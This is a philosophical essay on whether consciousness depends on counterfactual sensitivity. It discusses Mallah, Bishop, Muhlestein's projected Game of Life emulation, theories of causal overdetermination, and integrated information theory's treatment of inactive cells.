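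If we build a blinker's three-by-three grid as a heap of nine switches, one stays on, four stay off and the other four alternate. Someone who saw only this could think the switches were unconnected, with five stuck and four on timers. Even someone who knew that the heap was running a blinker on a grid couldn't tell the four corner switches apart, which leaves 24 possible arrangements of neighbours, counting rotations and reflections as the same.

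Mallah concedes that one could reconstruct the grid from the activity in the wires, but says that the reconstruction works only because it traces causes. He may be conceding too much, because if a switch sends no current while it is off, the wires leading from the corner switches carry no current for the whole run. The activity would then be the same whether such a wire was connected to the middle switch or cut just short of it, yet the corners are neighbours of the middle cell only if the connection is there.

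So Mallah is right that activity does not fix the computation. But Maudlin already believed this, as his Olympia example shows. His thesis was that activity fixes experience, and Mallah's point refutes this thesis only if one already assumes that experience depends on computation.

The random switches don't settle the matter, because they differ from the wired ones in what causes each change, just as the film of the blinker differs from the grid. Cutting one of the dead wires would be a fairer test. Mallah later pointed out, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* (2014), that an idle part still obeys the laws of motion even when the forces on it cancel, and so has "if-then" properties. This explains how a connected wire differs physically from a cut one, but not why that difference should change what anyone feels.

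### Computers that derail

Mallah does not require a conscious machine to respond correctly to every input. He considers a computer that runs normally on one input but "derails" on others because it lacks the machinery to handle them. It no longer implements the original automaton, but it implements a related one, which Mallah thinks may be sufficient for consciousness. A system that merely "replays a movie" shows the same activity without checking at every step whether it has derailed. Mallah says such a system implements no interesting computation and cannot be conscious.

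Mallah also considers a computer that finds its current state in an enormous table and moves to the successor listed there. He accepts this as a genuine implementation as long as the computer skips no steps. A film also stores its states in order, but nothing uses the present frame to find the next.

This answers the problem of the robot whose unused instructions someone has erased, so that by Chalmers's definition it no longer runs its program. Mallah can say that it runs a closely related program, one that crashes on some inputs, and that it sees red as before. But the experience then no longer requires full counterfactual sensitivity, so he has to say how much sensitivity is necessary.

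Mallah gives examples in the 2014 paper but no general rule. In one, a fuse would blow if the computer entered certain states. In another, a monitor would force the computer back onto a recorded sequence if the computer departed from it, which never happens. Such a device can be called a counterfactual eraser. Mallah treats it as lying outside the computer, which then does exactly what an ordinary computer would do.

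Mallah also describes two rows of switches. One holds a question in binary digits, and the other happens to be set to the right answer. For any other question, the answer would be right only if a man called Bob came by and set the switches, which he won't do. Mallah says this is a trivial computation, because anyone could match any row of digits to the answer, and so it can't have the same consciousness as a machine that works the answer out.

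Checking at every step can't be what separates these cases. Suppose that when the lamps showed the wrong pattern, the sensors in the small Olympia for the blinker stopped the timer but didn't start a computer. The device would still check for derailment at every step, but the timer would supply each new pattern and nothing would count neighbours. This seems closer to a film than to a computer. If so, what matters is whether the present state helps to produce the next one. That concerns what happens during the run, so a computationalist could require it without requiring every unused response.

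Mallah must also reply to Bishop, who argued that gradually replacing a system's responses with fixed ones could not make its experience fade. Mallah imagines removing parts of a brain one at a time while an outside source, by luck or prediction, supplies the remaining parts with exactly the signals they would have received. What is left of the brain behaves as before, so the person never makes a mental note of any change. But near the end, what is left is too simple to have the original experiences. Mallah concludes that consciousness must have become partial along the way without the person noticing.

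This undermines the assumption that a person would notice if their experience faded, and Mallah accepts that computationalists can then no longer use Chalmers's replacement argument to support their view. It gives less support to the claim that unused responses matter, because removing parts of a brain also removes their activity. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on activity would therefore also expect experience to shrink. By contrast, when Bishop's robot loses instructions that its processor never reads, all its activity continues.

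## A brain emulation on a lit array, 2013

In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (*Cognitive Computation*), Muhlestein (2013) shines extra light on the parts of a working computer and leaves them all in place, whereas Bishop deleted parts. He argues that the light would remove the computer's counterfactual sensitivity without changing how it computes. Marchal's projected film was an important inspiration, but it stood in for broken gates, while Muhlestein's light falls on cells that all still work.

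### Woody and the rose

Muhlestein supposes that researchers have scanned the brain of a volunteer called Woody and written a program that emulates it. The program might model neural circuits, single neurons or individual atoms, as long as it behaves over time as Woody's brain would. A simulated body and surroundings supply it with sights, sounds and a sense of where its limbs are, and respond to the signals it sends to its muscles. Once the human and emulated Woodys are both satisfied that everything works, the human leaves, and "Woody" from then on means the emulation.

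The experimenters save the computer's complete state. They then ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, while feeding his olfactory centre the signals that a rose would cause. Woody answers that he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. Everyone in the dispute can accept that an accurate emulation would say this, but they disagree about whether it smells anything. Muhlestein uses "consciousness" to mean whatever vanishes under anaesthesia and in deep sleep, and he invites readers who think it is an illusion to ask when the illusion occurs.

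Unlike a living brain, Woody can go through exactly the same states twice. The program takes its random numbers from a table filled in advance, perhaps with a quantum device, and the table is part of the saved state. If the experimenters restore that state and supply the same inputs, every step repeats and Woody gives the same answer. So if Woody smelled the rose the first time, he should smell it every time. A computationalist has to agree, because the two runs are the same computation in every respect, including what would have happened on other inputs.

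Muhlestein then moves Woody to an enormous physical version of the Game of Life. Each cell has photodetectors that pick up light from its eight neighbours. A logic unit combines their readings with the cell's internally stored state and applies Conway's rule, and a lamp displays the result. A clock makes all the cells read their detectors in the middle of each cycle, which leaves time for every logic unit to finish and every lamp to settle before the next reading. Each cell acts on its neighbours directly, so Meeker's point about a single processor making all the changes doesn't apply.

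A large enough array can run Woody's program and produce the same answer about the rose. According to computationalism, this "free-running array" also produces the same experience of its smell.

### A recording on top of the run

The experimenters film the lamps while Woody answers. They restore the saved state, run the array again on the same inputs, and project the film onto it in sync with the run. Light now falls on each lamp exactly when that lamp is lit, and some of it scatters into the neighbours' detectors.

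As before, the detectors register "on" for the same cells, the logic units reach the same results, and Woody reports the rose. But a cell can no longer signal "off" while the projector is shining on it, because its neighbours would pick up the projector's light even if the cell's own lamp were dark. By Muhlestein's definition the array is no longer fully sensitive, because these cells could not respond correctly to every valid input. If the experimenters asked a different question with the projector still running, light from the old run would soon wreck the new one.

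Anyone who thinks consciousness requires full counterfactual sensitivity must therefore say that the smell disappears when the projector comes on. Muhlestein finds this mysterious. Olympia's arm and, by the end, Bishop's robot have lost the machinery that did the computing, but every logic unit in the projected array still computes its next state from the light that reaches it.

He then adds an input checker, which compares the incoming signals with the recorded ones and switches the projector off as soon as they differ. The array could now handle any question, so it has regained its sensitivity to inputs and presumably the smell of the rose. Yet the checker does nothing to the cells as long as the inputs match. It is even less involved in the computation than the copies of Klara beside Olympia's troughs, which would at least have taken over the computation, while the checker would only turn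 off the projector.

The experimenters could manage without a checker. The design might happen to prevent anyone from reaching the switch that changes the inputs without first turning the projector off. Or the experimenters might promise to turn it off before asking Woody anything new. Muhlestein remarks that Woody would then be conscious "to the degree that we keep our promises".

The promise is awkward for computationalists who count anything that would affect the outcome as part of the system. They could exclude the experimenters by drawing the boundary around the array, but that would also exclude the projector, and they would have to say whether light from outside can change what the array computes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) offers another way to disregard such additions. It answers Maudlin by saying that idle parts do not carry the counterfactuals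 that matter for consciousness. If so, a switch that nobody ever throws couldn't bring back an experience that the projector had removed.

### Muhlestein's four objections

Muhlestein considers the direct reply that projected Woody isn't conscious because he lacks counterfactual sensitivity, and asks how the system could detect this lack. The logic units can't detect it, because photons of the same wavelength are identical whatever their source. He doesn't see how a property that emerged from that level could differ if everything at that level is the same.

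The demand for detection is too strong. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't detect that consciousness has gone, and a computationalist needn't claim that Woody would. But a computationalist must still explain why the projector should matter to what Woody feels. Chalmers's observation that no physical property has an obvious connection with experience doesn't explain this.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Hardcastle had said this about Maudlin's argument, and Chrisley made a similar charge against Bishop in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*. If the array were multiplying 6 by 7, the same reasoning would seem to show that multiplication isn't a matter of computation either. Muhlestein replies that this begs the question. Everyone agrees that the projected array gives the right answer, whether that is 42 or a remark about a rose, and the dispute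 is about whether consciousness accompanies it.

He illustrates this with people who believe that multiplying 6 by 7 produces both 42 and a wonderful phenomenon called Life-the-Universe-and-Everything-ness. (In Douglas Adams's novels, 42 is the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything.) They believe the phenomenon occurs only when something really carries out the multiplication. The projector should worry them, though not people who only want the answer, because it blurs the difference between multiplying and replaying a multiplication. Maudlin could have answered Hardcastle in much the same way.

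A critic might instead blame the table of random numbers. Muhlestein sees no reason why fresh random numbers should make a computation feel different. Standish later suggested there might be one, because a conscious computation may need input from non-computational surroundings. But Woody used the stored table on the first run, so someone who objects to the table has to say that Woody was never conscious, with or without a projector, and that running the right program was therefore not enough.

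The last objection is that Woody's final state is the same in every case, so it doesn't matter whether he was conscious before reaching it. Perhaps it doesn't matter much when the experience is of a rose. But Muhlestein asks what we should say if the experimenters made all of Woody's pain sensors fire at their maximum rate for what would be a long time to him. This would harm nobody if Woody is only a pattern of lights, but it raises a moral question if he is more than that.

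He concludes that computationalism is false. He thinks the simplest view is that the projector has no effect on the physics of the computation, and so no effect on any experience the computation produces. Computationalists who insist on counterfactual sensitivity would need a non-physical explanation of why the experience stopped, while those who drop it would have to attribute experience to Olympia's arm and to Putnam's rock. Neither problem arises if the free-running Woody never smelled anything.

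Muhlestein admits that this leaves a difficulty, because the emulation would still answer every question about its experiences just as the human Woody would, and people would be very tempted to grant it full rights. It might even recommend that they have their own brains scanned and uploaded by a method that destroys the original. He advises people to accept only if they clearly understand consciousness and the upload includes whatever hardware consciousness needs.

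### What the projector takes away

The argument relies on the projector removing the array's counterfactual sensitivity and leaving the local processing unchanged. Muhlestein doesn't work through an example, but the blinker is small enough to test both claims. Its recorded run is a row of three cells, then a column of three, then the row again. With the projector on, a cell's neighbours read it as "on" if its lamp is lit or the projector is shining on it. The projector can't change a cell's own record of its state, because the logic unit holds that internally.

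Suppose the right-hand cell of the row is off at the start. By Conway's rule, the grid should be blank at the next step. But the projector lights that cell's position, so the cells above and below the middle still detect three lit neighbours and turn on. The middle cell detects two and stays on, so the array still reaches the recorded column.

Suppose instead that the row is complete and an extra cell is live above the middle one. The projector shines only on cells whose lamps are already lit, so it doesn't change any reading. Seven cells are on at the next step, as the rule requires, and the array no longer matches the recorded run.

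```
                 start     next, free-running   next, projected
 end cell        . . .     . . .                . # .
 missing         # # .     . . .                . # .
                 . . .     . . .                . # .
```

 extra cell      . # .     # # #                # # #
 above middle    # # #     # # #                # # #
                 . . .     . # .                . # .
```

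The array responds correctly for one more step. It responds incorrectly on the third step, when the projector shines on a row of cells whose lamps are all off by then.

The projector can add an "on" signal but can't remove one. On a three-by-three grid with every cell outside it off, 64 of the 512 possible starting patterns include the whole row, and the projected array takes the correct first step from all of them. Muhlestein therefore overstates when he describes projected Woody as having no counterfactual sensitivity, because by his own definition it has only lost full sensitivity.

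The projector can make up for many more missing signals than the example of one end cell suggests. If someone turned off every cell in Woody's array in the middle of his answer but left the projector running, the detectors would still register the recorded pattern. Any cell with three live neighbours in the recording would come on at the next step, whatever state it was in. The only cells that would wrongly stay dark are those that the recording keeps alive with exactly two live neighbours, like the middle cell of the blinker. They would stay dark only until the recording gave them three, or until they were due to go off anyway, and the projector would supply their light in the meantime. A computer made of moving gliders consists largely of cells that keep going off and coming on again, so Woody would very probably finish telling the experimenters about the rose.

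The same accident would end Woody on the free-running array, because a blank grid stays blank. If the projector can reconstruct nearly all of the computation from a blank grid, it is hard to maintain that the projector makes no difference to the computation.

The input checker wouldn't detect the accident, because the inputs haven't changed. It restores the array's ability to respond to a different input, but not each cell's ability to respond to a change in its neighbours. The array with the checker is fully sensitive by Muhlestein's definition, which mentions only valid inputs, but it fails Chalmers's requirement that the conditionals hold for every combination of cell states, however the cells got into them. A computationalist who follows Chalmers can therefore deny that the checker would restore the experience of smelling the rose.

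But the experimenters could install a better checker that compares every lamp with the recording at every step, much as Mallah requires a system to check for derailment, and turns the projector off at the first mismatch. All the conditionals would then be true again. This checker doesn't affect the cells on the actual run either, so the original question still arises.

### Two lights for one signal

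In a footnote, Muhlestein addresses the worry that projection gives the detectors extra light. He has a free-running lamp send its neighbours four times the light that a detector needs. When the projector is on, the lamp and the projector each supply twice what the detector needs, so the total stays the same. The clock also waits until the light from both sources has fully mixed. He infers that nobody can say which photons "really" indicated the cell's state.

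The lamps themselves are now only half as bright, so the array's activity isn't quite identical. Muhlestein would reply that this difference is irrelevant. In answer to Chrisley, he grants that the projected and free-running arrays differ physically. But two arrays would also differ physically if their clocks ran at different speeds or their lamps differed in brightness, and computationalists don't think those differences matter. To be relevant, a difference would have to make the two arrays logically inequivalent.

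The footnote itself describes such a difference. In the free-running array, if a lit lamp failed, the light reaching a neighbour's detector would drop from four times the threshold to nothing, and the reading would change to "off". In the projected array, the light would drop only to twice the threshold and the reading would still be "on", so the reading no longer depends on the lamp. The blinker's three-by-three grid has 40 connections from a cell to a neighbour. At every step, projection removes this dependence from the 18 that come from lit cells but not from the 22 that come from dark cells.

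Changing the brightness doesn't avoid the problem. There are four possibilities, depending on whether each source is strong enough to trigger a detector by itself:

```
 lamp alone     projector alone    neighbours read "on" when
 enough         not enough         the lamp is on
 enough         enough             either is on
 not enough     enough             the projector is on
 not enough     not enough         both are on
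```

(In the last case, the two together are enough.) With a weak projector and a strong lamp, the readings depend on the lamps as they always did, and the array keeps all of its counterfactual sensitivity. If the projector is strong enough to remove some of that sensitivity, the readings no longer depend on the lamps in the same way, which is the same change described differently. So the local processing is unchanged only in that the same readings and results occur in the same order and light from the lamps still contributes to them.

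Even so, Muhlestein can press his point by imagining that the experimenters use a dimmer switch to raise the projector's brightness from just under the threshold to just over it. Every reading and result stays the same. The only difference is how the detectors would have responded if a lamp had failed. Someone who requires full counterfactual sensitivity has to say that this small increase stops Woody from smelling the rose.

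### Is the lamp still a cause?

Philosophers call this arrangement causal overdetermination. Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) gives the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, and there is no more reason to call one the cause than the other.

Preemption is a different kind of redundancy, in which only one of the candidate causes produces the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who aim at a dictator, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. In Woody's array, neither the lamp nor the projector preempts the other, because the clock does not tick until their light has mixed.

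On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, neither vandal's throw broke the window by itself, but the two throws together did. Similarly, the lamp would not be a cause of the neighbour's reading, but the lamp and the projector together would be. David Lewis extended the theory to chains of events, each depending on the one before. This solves the case of the assassins but not that of the lamp. The lamp's photons depend on the lamp, but the reading doesn't depend on those photons, since the projector's would have been enough. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgements about symmetrical cases like this, and that we shouldn't use such cases to test a theory of causation.

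Schaffer argues that each throw is a cause by itself. Someone who knew about only one of the rocks could use it to predict and later explain the broken window, and a court would not excuse either vandal because of the other. Schaffer also points out that if one rock had been travelling faster or with more force, the window would have broken sooner or more violently. That last argument doesn't apply to the array. A detector registers only "on" or "off", at a moment set by the clock, so a brighter lamp would not change the reading.

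Schaffer's observation that overdetermination is common helps Muhlestein more. When a large rock breaks a window, its eastern half would often have broken it without the western half. The free-running lamps likewise send out four times the light a detector needs, so half of it was always redundant, and nobody would say that this redundancy prevented the array from computing. A computationalist has to object more specifically that the redundant light now comes from a source that would stay on if the cell went off.

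The disagreement about the lamp may reflect two ideas of causation, which Hall distinguishes in *Two Concepts of Causation*. One is dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, in which the cause helps to bring the effect about. Hall holds that the intrinsic features of the process between two events, together with the laws of nature, determine whether one produces the other. If so, when light from a lamp helps to trigger a detector, it is part of a productive process even if a second light is shining on the same detector.

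Computationalists can build their theory on either idea. If they choose dependence, they can say that the projector interrupts the computation wherever its light falls on a lit cell, and they can give a physical reason for this instead of the non-physical explanation that Muhlestein thinks they would be forced to give. But they have to accept that Woody's experience can end because of light that changed none of the readings.

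If they choose production, they can say that Woody still smells the rose, because his cells still bring about one another's states. The Conscious Entities blog post *a new light on computation* (2012), which discusses the paper, describes a view of this kind that its author, Peter, once held. On this view, a process may be conscious if its successive states cause one another in the right way. Overdetermination is then irrelevant, and the projector would matter only if it disrupted the causes already at work.

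Muhlestein mentions the possibility of relying on causal structure instead of counterfactual sensitivity, but objects that computationalists would then be left with Olympia's arm and Putnam's rock. Requiring each state to produce the next would exclude the rock, though. When a rock warms in the sun, one temperature does not produce the next by anything like the process in the machine table, whatever labels someone has attached to the temperatures. The requirement would also exclude Olympia's arm, for roughly the reason Barnes gave, since the water in a trough does almost nothing to cause the arm's next movement. So a computationalist could reasonably require this kind of causation without requiring full counterfactual sensitivity or accepting that experience is everywhere.

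That position has problems too. The first is defining production, and Hall calls his own analysis of it speculative. Andreas and Guenther (2022) offer an analysis of causation meant to cover overdetermination, preemption and several other cases, and they argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts fail in principle on some of these. But a general theory of causation would still leave open which causal patterns make a computation. Peter describes the same difficulty on Conscious Entities. He had felt that in a brain each event causes the next directly, whereas in a computer the causes run through a script, but he was no longer sure that this was right. The cells of Woody's array need no script, but his simulated neurons are patterns of many cells, and one neuron affects another only through the cells between them.

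The dimmer switch is also a problem for the production view. Muhlestein suggests changing the proportions of light from the two sources, and disconnecting the lamps while the projector continues to signal for them. If the experimenters gradually dim the lamps to nothing while turning up the projector, then near the end each lamp adds only a few photons to a detector that already gets several times the light it needs from the projector. Once the lamps are off, every reading comes from the film, and no cell affects any other. Someone who holds the production view must say that Woody has stopped smelling the rose by then, although every logic unit is doing just what it did on the free-running array. They must also decide whether the last few photons were still enough for a computation. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) raised a similar problem in *Does neural computation feel like something?* by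 replaying recorded activity into simulated neurons.

### Shutters instead of lamps

One of the variations that Muhlestein briefly describes near the end of the paper avoids overdetermining the "on" signals. Instead of a lamp, each cell has a shutter on top, which it opens to signal "on", letting light from an outside source through to its neighbours. Normally the source lights the whole array. To remove counterfactual sensitivity, the experimenters light only those cells that were on at the same step of the recorded run.

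A cell's neighbours now read "on" only if its shutter is open and the light is shining on it. The selective light can suppress an "on" signal but can't add one, which is the opposite of what the projector does. If the blinker starts with its right-hand cell missing, the two remaining cells signal normally, and the grid goes blank as the rule requires. If it starts with an extra cell above the middle, that cell opens its shutter but receives no light, so its neighbours behave as if it were off. The next pattern is then the recorded column instead of the correct seven cells.

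An extra cell at a corner of the grid detects two lit neighbours at every step, so it stays lit indefinitely, but no other cell ever responds to it. Similarly, in the projected array, if the blinker's middle cell starts unlit, it stays unlit indefinitely, and its neighbours behave as if it were lit.

The numbers are reversed as well. Of the 40 connections on the three-by-three grid, the 18 from lit cells still depend on what those cells do, and the 22 from dark cells don't. The shutter array is certain to take the correct first step only from the eight starting patterns with no live cells outside the row, compared with 64 patterns for the projected array. Both may get some of the others right by coincidence. The two methods remove different counterfactuals, and neither removes all of them.

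This makes the shutter array the better case for Muhlestein. On the recorded run, the light that the experimenters remove would only have fallen on closed shutters, so every detector receives exactly what it received before, and he does not need to balance two sources against each other. Every "on" reading still depends on the neighbour's open shutter, which still lets through the light that produces the reading, so a computationalist cannot object that there is a second cause.

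Only the "off" readings have stopped depending on a neighbour. They still matter to Conway's rule, because one extra lit neighbour can change what a cell does next. In Hall's terms, something that fails to happen can be a cause in the sense of dependence but not production. A computationalist who relies on production can therefore say that the shutter array has lost nothing, and that Woody smells the rose. One who requires every dependence has to say that Woody smells nothing, because some cells that stayed shut would have had no light to let through if they had opened.

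## Whether inactive cells count

The shutter array leaves every "on" signal alone and interferes only with cells that stay off. Muhlestein lists a more drastic variation, powering down every cell that was never on during the recorded run. He doesn't discuss it further, but it needs less equipment than the others because these cells signalled only by staying dark, which takes no power. If a cell that was on at some point loses power, the experimenters have to project light onto it so that its neighbours still receive its signals.

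The four corner cells of the blinker's three-by-three grid are never on. If someone cuts their power, the row still turns into a column and back, and the other five cells detect exactly what they detected before. But the corners can no longer come on, which would matter if an extra cell were live above the middle of the row. Conway's rule would then require seven live cells at the next step, including the two upper corners, and the damaged grid would produce only five.

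```
 start       next by the rule     next with dead corners
 . # .       # # #                . # .
 # # #       # # #                # # #
 . . .       . # .                . # .
```

The damaged grid satisfies only 23 of the 512 conditionals that Chalmers requires, fewer than the 84 that still hold when a lit lamp replaces the middle cell. By his definition, it does not implement the original grid. A computationalist who requires all the conditionals must therefore say that Woody would stop smelling the rose if the experimenters powered down the cells in his array that never lit up, even though all the other cells would behave as before.

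The computationalist might reply that the dark cells were doing something. In the blinker, a working corner cell detects two lit neighbours at every step, and its logic unit computes that the cell should stay off. Cutting the power stops this computation, so the array's activity changes slightly. But the computation has no effect outside the cell, because the neighbours detect the same darkness whether the cell computed that state or can't light up at all. So the corner cells contribute to what the other cells do only if staying dark counts as a contribution.

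### Missing gliders and empty boards

In *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, St Jules (2022) raised the same problem about neurons. ("Counterfactual robustness" is another name for counterfactual sensitivity.) Suppose that someone is being tortured, and the neurons that aren't firing vanish from their brain. The other neurons keep firing as before, so the person goes on screaming and begging. St Jules found it absurd that the pain might stop, and described this dependence of pain on inactive neurons as "spooky action from alternate histories".

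St Jules also worried that if only the pattern of actual events matters, the pattern might occur in ordinary objects. By St Jules's estimate, a human brain has at most about 10¹⁴ neuron firings in a second, while a litre of water contains at least 10²⁵ atoms, all interacting. A wall might contain a set of particles whose interactions match those of a brain in pain. St Jules wasn't sure such a match would be easy to find, because the forces between the particles would also have to cause their states in the right way.

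One commenter objected that a silent neuron is still there, and that not firing is something a neuron can do, just like firing. St Jules agreed that the neuron's presence was a physical difference, but replied that empty space would have played the same role. Another comment described a brain whose neurons pop into existence just in time to act on the next ones and then vanish. St Jules accepted that this brain would be conscious as normal, as long as the signals still passed between the neurons.

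Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a person can lose counterfactual robustness without anyone touching them. If somebody could predict exactly what a person would do, they could surround the person with hidden cameras and a bomb that goes off at the first departure from the prediction. The person could then no longer respond properly to anything unexpected. St Jules replied that the same unmodified brain would still respond properly in other surroundings, whereas a wall would have to be rebuilt to do so.

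The same participant used the Game of Life to argue that inactive parts have effects. A gap in a stream of gliders stands for a 0, and the output of a gate can depend on it. The gap contains only dark cells, so if the 0 has an effect, dark cells must have effects. But an empty board also contains only dark cells. If each acts on its neighbours, the board is full of causal links, and one could trace almost any pattern through them. The participant thought this couldn't be right either.

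Under Conway's rule, a dead cell comes on only if exactly three of its neighbours are live. If someone switched on one or two cells of an empty board, no other cell would come on, and the board would be empty again at the next step. So if one cell affects another only when changing the first alone would have changed the second's next state, no cell on an empty board affects any of its neighbours. The absence of a glider can still make a difference, because adding a glider would switch on five cells at once.

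A blinker's next state depends on the dark cells around it. If the upper left corner had been on while the row was lit, the cell above the middle would have had four live neighbours instead of three and would not have come on. One can apply this test to all 40 connections on the three-by-three grid by changing the cell at one end and checking whether the cell at the other end differs at the next step. It does for 16 of the 22 connections from dark cells, but for only 8 of the 18 from lit cells. The corners account for 8 of the 16, and cutting their power removes all 8 of those dependences.

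By this test, inactive cells can matter a great deal without an empty board being full of causal links. The empty board still has some links, because groups of three or more cells would have made a difference. The forum participant suggested another way to exclude such a board, based on how much information it contains. One can easily prove that every cell of an empty board will stay dark, whereas predicting a complicated board may require simulating every step. This separates an empty board from a working computer, but it doesn't help with the powered-down cells, because the run is just as complicated without them.

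### Counting only the signals that were sent

St Jules preferred to count only active signals. On this proposal, a neuron plays a part in an experience if it has just received a signal, has just fired, and has sent another neuron a signal it could not have sent if removed. The only counterfactual the proposal uses is the one in which the neuron is missing, so it ignores what the neuron would have done with other inputs. Dead cells send no signals, so an empty board has no causal links, and the blinker loses none when its corners lose their power.

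The NOT gate, in which a gun's stream of gliders crosses an input stream B, is a good test of this proposal.

```
 input B       gun's glider     output
 glider        destroyed        nothing
 no glider     gets through     glider
```

When B contains a glider, nothing travels on to the next gate. When B has a gap, a glider from the gun travels on, but it would have taken the same path if B's track had never existed. No signal passes from the input to the output in either case. If only signals count, the gate never connects its input to its output, although the output depends entirely on the input.

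The AND gate, which sends "not B" across a third stream C, has the same problem. When B and C each contain a glider, B's glider destroys a glider from the gun that would otherwise have destroyed C's. The output glider is therefore C's, and B contributed only by removing an obstacle. Anyone who traced active signals through a computer made of such gates would find many short chains ending in collisions, and would miss much of what makes it a computer. Brains also use absences in this way. Some neurons inhibit others, and a neuron can start to fire because one that was inhibiting it has stopped firing.

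A builder could avoid silent zeros by giving every bit two tracks, with a glider on one track for 1 and on the other for 0. A NOT gate then only has to swap the tracks, and a signal passes through it whatever the input. But this design computes the same function as one that writes 0 as a gap, and it would be strange if only the design with gliders for 0 produced an experience. A computationalist can hardly accept that difference, but St Jules could, because the post leans towards an identity theory, on which an experience is a particular physical process rather than anything that computes the right function.

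### Inactive but not inactivated

Integrated information theory, created by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives inactive units a role in consciousness by design. Its supporters begin with properties they think every experience has, such as being unified and being this particular experience rather than another. They require the physical basis of an experience to have corresponding properties. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) define the physical properties in terms of cause–effect power, a system's capacity to make a difference to itself and to be affected in turn.

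The calculation starts from a transition probability matrix, a table giving the probability of each possible next state for each possible present state. To fill it in, an experimenter would put the system into every possible state, including those it never enters by itself, and record what followed. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, accordingly define cause–effect power over all the system's possible past and future states. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, make the availability of alternatives a separate requirement. A system in its present state must keep a repertoire of states available to itself, as well as make a specific one more probable.

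It follows that a neuron can contribute to an experience without firing. Marshall and colleagues predict that a person could be conscious while the relevant neurons were inactive, provided that they could have fired ("inactive but not inactivated"). A drug that prevented these neurons from firing would remove their contribution.

Suppose that two cells, A and B, each copy the other's last state, and that both are off. They will stay off unless someone disturbs them. Now suppose someone disables A, so that it stays off even when an experimenter tries to switch it on.

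```
 state tried     next state,        next state,
 A    B          both working       A disabled
 off  off        off  off           off  off
 off  on         on   off           off  off
 on   off        off  on            off  off
 on   on         on   on            off  off
```

In the full matrix, each row has a 1 under the next state listed here and a 0 under the other three. The undisturbed pair always uses the first row, the only one that is the same in both columns.

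The theory's next test is whether the pair is more than two separate cells. The test cuts a connection in the model and replaces it with noise, so that a coin toss, rather than A's actual state, determines the input B receives from A. When both cells work, this lowers B's chance of being off at the next step from 1 to ½, so B depended on A. Cutting the connection from B to A has the same effect on A. But when A is disabled, B ends up off whichever way the coin falls, so the cut changes nothing.

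The quantity φ measures how much difference the least damaging cut makes. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system is just a collection of parts. Disabling A therefore reduces φ to zero, even though both cells are dark before and after. The theory attributes a tiny degree of experience to the working pair and none to the damaged one.

In a larger system, many overlapping sets of units may have a φ above zero. Only the set with the highest φ counts, and Tononi and his colleagues call it a complex. They then work out what each group of units within the complex specifies about its causes and effects, and add up the contributions of these groups and their relations to get the total, Φ. Idle parts can matter only if they belong to the complex. A silent neuron inside it contributes to the experience, but the cameras and the bomb around the predictable person would presumably lie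 outside it.

However, the theory can treat systems with matching counterfactuals differently. Suppose that in another pair of cells, A keeps its own state and B changes state whenever A is on. Like the copying pair, this pair has two states that stay as they are and two that alternate with each other, so the same finite-state automaton describes both pairs if their states are suitably labelled. But A never depends on B in the new pair, so cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing and φ is zero. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with three systems of three units each. All three produce the same outputs from the same inputs and have the same diagram of transitions between overall states, but they are wired differently and so, according to the theory, differ in whatever they experience. Chalmers would also distinguish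 such systems, because his combinatorial-state automata specify how each component depends on the others.

The prediction about silent neurons would be very hard to test, because if inactivating them left all other activity unchanged, the person would say the same things and form the same memories. St Jules argued against counterfactual robustness on the grounds that the missing neurons affect neither the brain's activity nor the person's reports.

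Marshall and colleagues also cite a clinical measure called the perturbational complexity index as evidence for the theory. Doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is, which distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients very reliably. The measure concerns how a brain reacts to a disturbance, but brains that react differently usually also differ in their activity beforehand. Slow waves of activity pass through the brain in dreamless sleep, for instance. The measure's success is therefore compatible with the view that only activity matters.

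### Rings of five and six cells

In *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) applied the theory to the simplest cellular automata, in which each cell responds only to itself and its neighbours on either side. Three cells can be on or off in eight ways, and a rule sets the cell's next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Many of these are equivalent if left is swapped with right or "on" with "off", which leaves 88 classes. The study covered all 88, on rings of five and six cells.

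Calculating Φ takes a long time even for systems this small, so the researchers calculated it for only 6 of the 32 possible states of the five-cell ring and 7 of the 64 states of the six-cell ring. They chose states with different numbers of live cells and averaged the results.

```
 rule    what a cell does next                       average Φ
 0       goes off                                    0
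 204     stays as it is                              0
 51      changes to its opposite                     0
 170     copies its right-hand neighbour             1
 15      takes the opposite of its left neighbour    1
 128     is on if it and both neighbours are on      low
 90      is on if exactly one neighbour is on        high on odd rings
 106     copies its right-hand neighbour, but does   highest of the
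         the opposite if it and its left-hand        "complex" rules
         neighbour are both on
```

("Complex" refers to Stephen Wolfram's classification of the rules by their usual behaviour from random starting patterns. His other classes contain the rules that lead to uniform patterns, to stable or repeating ones, and to apparently random ones.)

A ring of cells can have zero Φ while its cells are active, and positive Φ while they are all off. Under rule 51, every cell changes at every step, but Φ is zero because no cell affects any other. Under rule 106, a ring whose cells are all off stays off forever, but Albantakis and Tononi found that a five-cell ring in this state has all 31 of the "concepts" that five cells could have. (A concept is a cell or group of cells whose present state constrains the ring's past and future in a way that its separate parts do not.) Under rule 0, a ring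 whose cells are all off also stays off forever, but it has no concepts.

Two rings can both do nothing indefinitely, yet one can have a high Φ and the other none. The forum participant thought that a theory must be wrong if it implies causal links all over an empty board. Albantakis and Tononi accept such links, and write that even inactive systems can have rich cause–effect structures.

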